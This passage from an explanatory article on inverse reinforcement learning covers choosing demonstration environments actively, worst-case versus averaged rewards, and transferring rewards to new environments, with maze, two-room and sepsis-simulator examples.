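| GAIL in one fixed environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
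| Robust imitation across environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With both kinds of list, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator. Each combination of state and action had its own weight, so no restriction, such as making the reward depend only on the state, ruled out the wrong explanations. An agent that plans well for the wrong reward can do more harm than one that repeats familiar actions.

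With the uniformly diverse lists, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. The active learner chose each environment about equally often. Variety also helped imitation. RIME, which learns a single policy from demonstrations in varied environments, lost far less than IRL in one environment.

The choice mattered more with the unevenly diverse lists, where cycling did barely better than behavioural cloning. The active learner concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the rest of the list, and on the one most unlike the others. In another comparison, where all the listed environments identified the same parts of the reward, all the methods performed similarly on the list, and imitation did as well as inferring a reward.

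### What an unsolvable maze can show

Villin and colleagues also used lists of 100 random 49-cell mazes, in which the demonstrator earned a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same suboptimality with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator heads for a goal and spends little time elsewhere, so the recordings reveal little about the other cells. The learner may be unable to tell whether the demonstrator values a corridor for its own sake or only as a route to the goal. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, a demonstrator who valued a corridor would go there and stay. A maximum-entropy demonstrator instead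 wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward.

An unsolvable maze provides no information about the goals themselves, so the learner needs solvable mazes too. The inference also depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator. A person in an unsolvable maze might simply sit down in the nearest cell, and the learner would mistake this for a preference for that cell.

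### What active choice requires

The experiments used small environments with a finite number of states, in which the learner could calculate optimal policies exactly. It had to do this for every environment on the list after each active round, which would take a lot of computation for a robot arm. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the features that make up the reward. Villin and colleagues suggest using features from the last layer of a neural network, but they haven't tested this.

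The length of the warm-up is another weak point, because the learner can't calculate it without knowing the true reward. The version that skipped the warm-up did better in the experiments, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

Active choice also starts without a prior from other tasks, so even its best result in the mazes took 20 demonstrations of one reward. A prior like those of MandRIL or PEMIRL might reduce that number, but Villin and colleagues don't combine one with active choice.

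If the demonstrator is available for only one session, the learner can choose all the environments beforehand. It calculates the curvature as if the reward were zero and the demonstrator acted at random. The guarantee is looser, but the error still shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

Without more demonstrations, most IRL methods in effect pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest:

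min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

Here r ranges over all the rewards that fit the data, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. If the learner has to act in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is the policy's suboptimality there. The choice x can also be a prediction or a reward. The robust reward doesn't have to fit the data itself, just as the centre of a ring isn't part of the ring.

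They call the value of this expression the *uninformativeness* of the data for the purpose at hand. Skalse and colleagues had asked only whether the data are sufficient for a given purpose. Uninformativeness also measures how much the learner could lose if the data are insufficient.

In the worked example, a road has three lanes with a ball, a square or a triangle in some places. Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to predict how much more she would like a car that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Among the rewards that fit all six, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02.

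The robust prediction is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The actual error of the robust prediction was only 0.19, but the learner couldn't have known that. The range also includes zero, so the data don't determine which car Alice would prefer, and reporting only the midpoint would hide this.

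Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, makes predictions of this kind efficiently because it only has to find the two ends of the range. It doesn't find the robust policy for a new environment, which is harder because the best policy to compare against changes with the reward. That calculation is generally intractable.

### Averaging over the compatible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest that planning for the worst case may be too cautious. They instead minimise the weighted average suboptimality over the compatible rewards, which is much easier. The best possible return under each reward doesn't depend on what the learner does, so the learner only needs to maximise its average return. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the learner can take the weighted average of the rewards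 and find the best policy for it.

The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-room example went left, and the learner considers three explanations: the demonstrator likes being in L, wants to stay out of R, or likes going left. Each preference is worth 1. After the swap, the first two explanations favour "right" and the third favours "left".

| How often the learner goes right | Loss if the demonstrator likes L | Loss if they avoid R | Loss if they like going left | Average loss | Largest loss |
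|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

With equal weights, the averaging learner always goes right. The worst-case learner tosses a coin, which guarantees a loss of no more than 0.5.

The average depends on how the learner counts explanations, though. Liking L and avoiding R are the same preference here, because the two rewards differ only by a constant. If the learner counts them as one explanation, the average no longer favours either action, while the worst-case choice stays the same. The worst-case approach is also partly arbitrary, because it needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Without one, every policy's largest loss would usually be infinite.

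Counting rewards is a problem for real priors too. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior that gives equal weight to all rewards whose scores lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can still favour some policies over others. Suppose one door leads to a room with two further exits and another leads to a dead end. If all the scores are random, the first door is more often the better choice, because the agent can pick the better of the two exits. So before seeing any demonstrations, a learner with this prior already expects demonstrators to choose the first door.

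Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that limits long-run values instead of scores. Every policy they consider is then equally likely to be the one demonstrated in the original environment. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator who visits every state, the average of the compatible rewards is, up to scale and a constant,

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions. Both formulas reward the learner for doing what the demonstrator did. In the two-room example, the logarithm of the policy is the reward that sends the agent left after the swap.

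A learner that averages over everything compatible with the demonstrations, with no preference among policies, ends up close to imitating the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in a 10 × 10 grid where they reversed the effects of the arrow actions after the demonstration. The new policies largely repeated the demonstrator's actions, even though those actions now moved the agent the opposite way. Lazzati and Metelli didn't score the policies against a true reward, so the test illustrates how the averaging rule behaves but not how well it works.

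Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge Fu and colleagues' finding that the average reward can fail in new environments, but defend it as the best choice for someone with no further information. Anyone who believes that people care more about rooms than about directions can give more weight to rewards based on rooms, and the average then favours going right after the swap. The method applies only to finite sets of states and needs enough recordings to estimate the demonstrator's policy.

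### Learning the reward with the new environment in view

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes the learner has already resolved the ambiguity with a convention. The convention fixes the average one-step reward in each state under a chosen *anchor policy*, which leaves exactly one compatible reward. The learner must then estimate that reward and use it in a new environment without adding unnecessary errors.

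The usual approach estimates the reward from the demonstrations, freezes it, and then uses it to solve the control problem in the new environment, so any error in the estimate carries over. The coupled approach solves both sets of equations together, so the estimate for the old environment can still change while the learner works on the new one. The coupled approach needs recordings of what actions do in the new environment, but these don't have to come from an expert.

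The coupled approach can correct for a leftover fitting error. Suppose a long-run value q should satisfy q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10. If the fitting stops at 9, the right-hand side is 9.1, which leaves a gap of 0.1. Dividing that gap by 1 − 0.9 gives the missing 1. Solving the two environments together builds an equivalent correction into the equation for the new one, so small fitting errors from the old environment have no direct effect, to a first approximation.

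The correction doesn't help if the learner has misjudged the old environment's dynamics, because the learner calculates the correction from those same dynamics. It also doesn't fix errors about the new environment's dynamics or a bad convention. For example, if the anchor policy in the two rooms is always to go right, with a reward of zero, the only compatible reward gives 1 for going left. Even if the learner estimates that reward perfectly, it will choose the wrong action after the swap for someone who likes room L.

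The researchers tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the old one in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and level of randomness in the policy. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, each with 20 steps. A third method started from the frozen-reward solution and learned a joint correction to it.

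| Average error | Learn first, then transfer | Coupled | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of action values in the new environment | 5.413 | 3.173 | 3.262 |
| Squared error of state values in the new environment | 83.38 | 6.739 | 6.415 |
| Squared error of the inferred reward | 5.632 | 4.756 | 18.62 |
| Reward lost by the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Coupling reduced the error in state values by 92%, but it reduced the policy's loss of reward by less than 2%. A policy depends on how the actions within a state compare, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change it. More accurate values would matter more to a hospital that wanted to know how well a treatment policy would work, not just which treatment to give. The gains were largest when expert data were scarce, but that still meant 2,500 episodes, far more than one demonstration.

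The joint correction produced a reward with more than three times the error of the frozen one, but its policy was slightly better. Most of the extra error came from its estimates for giving no treatment. That action was the anchor, so a mistake about it carried over to the reward of every other action.
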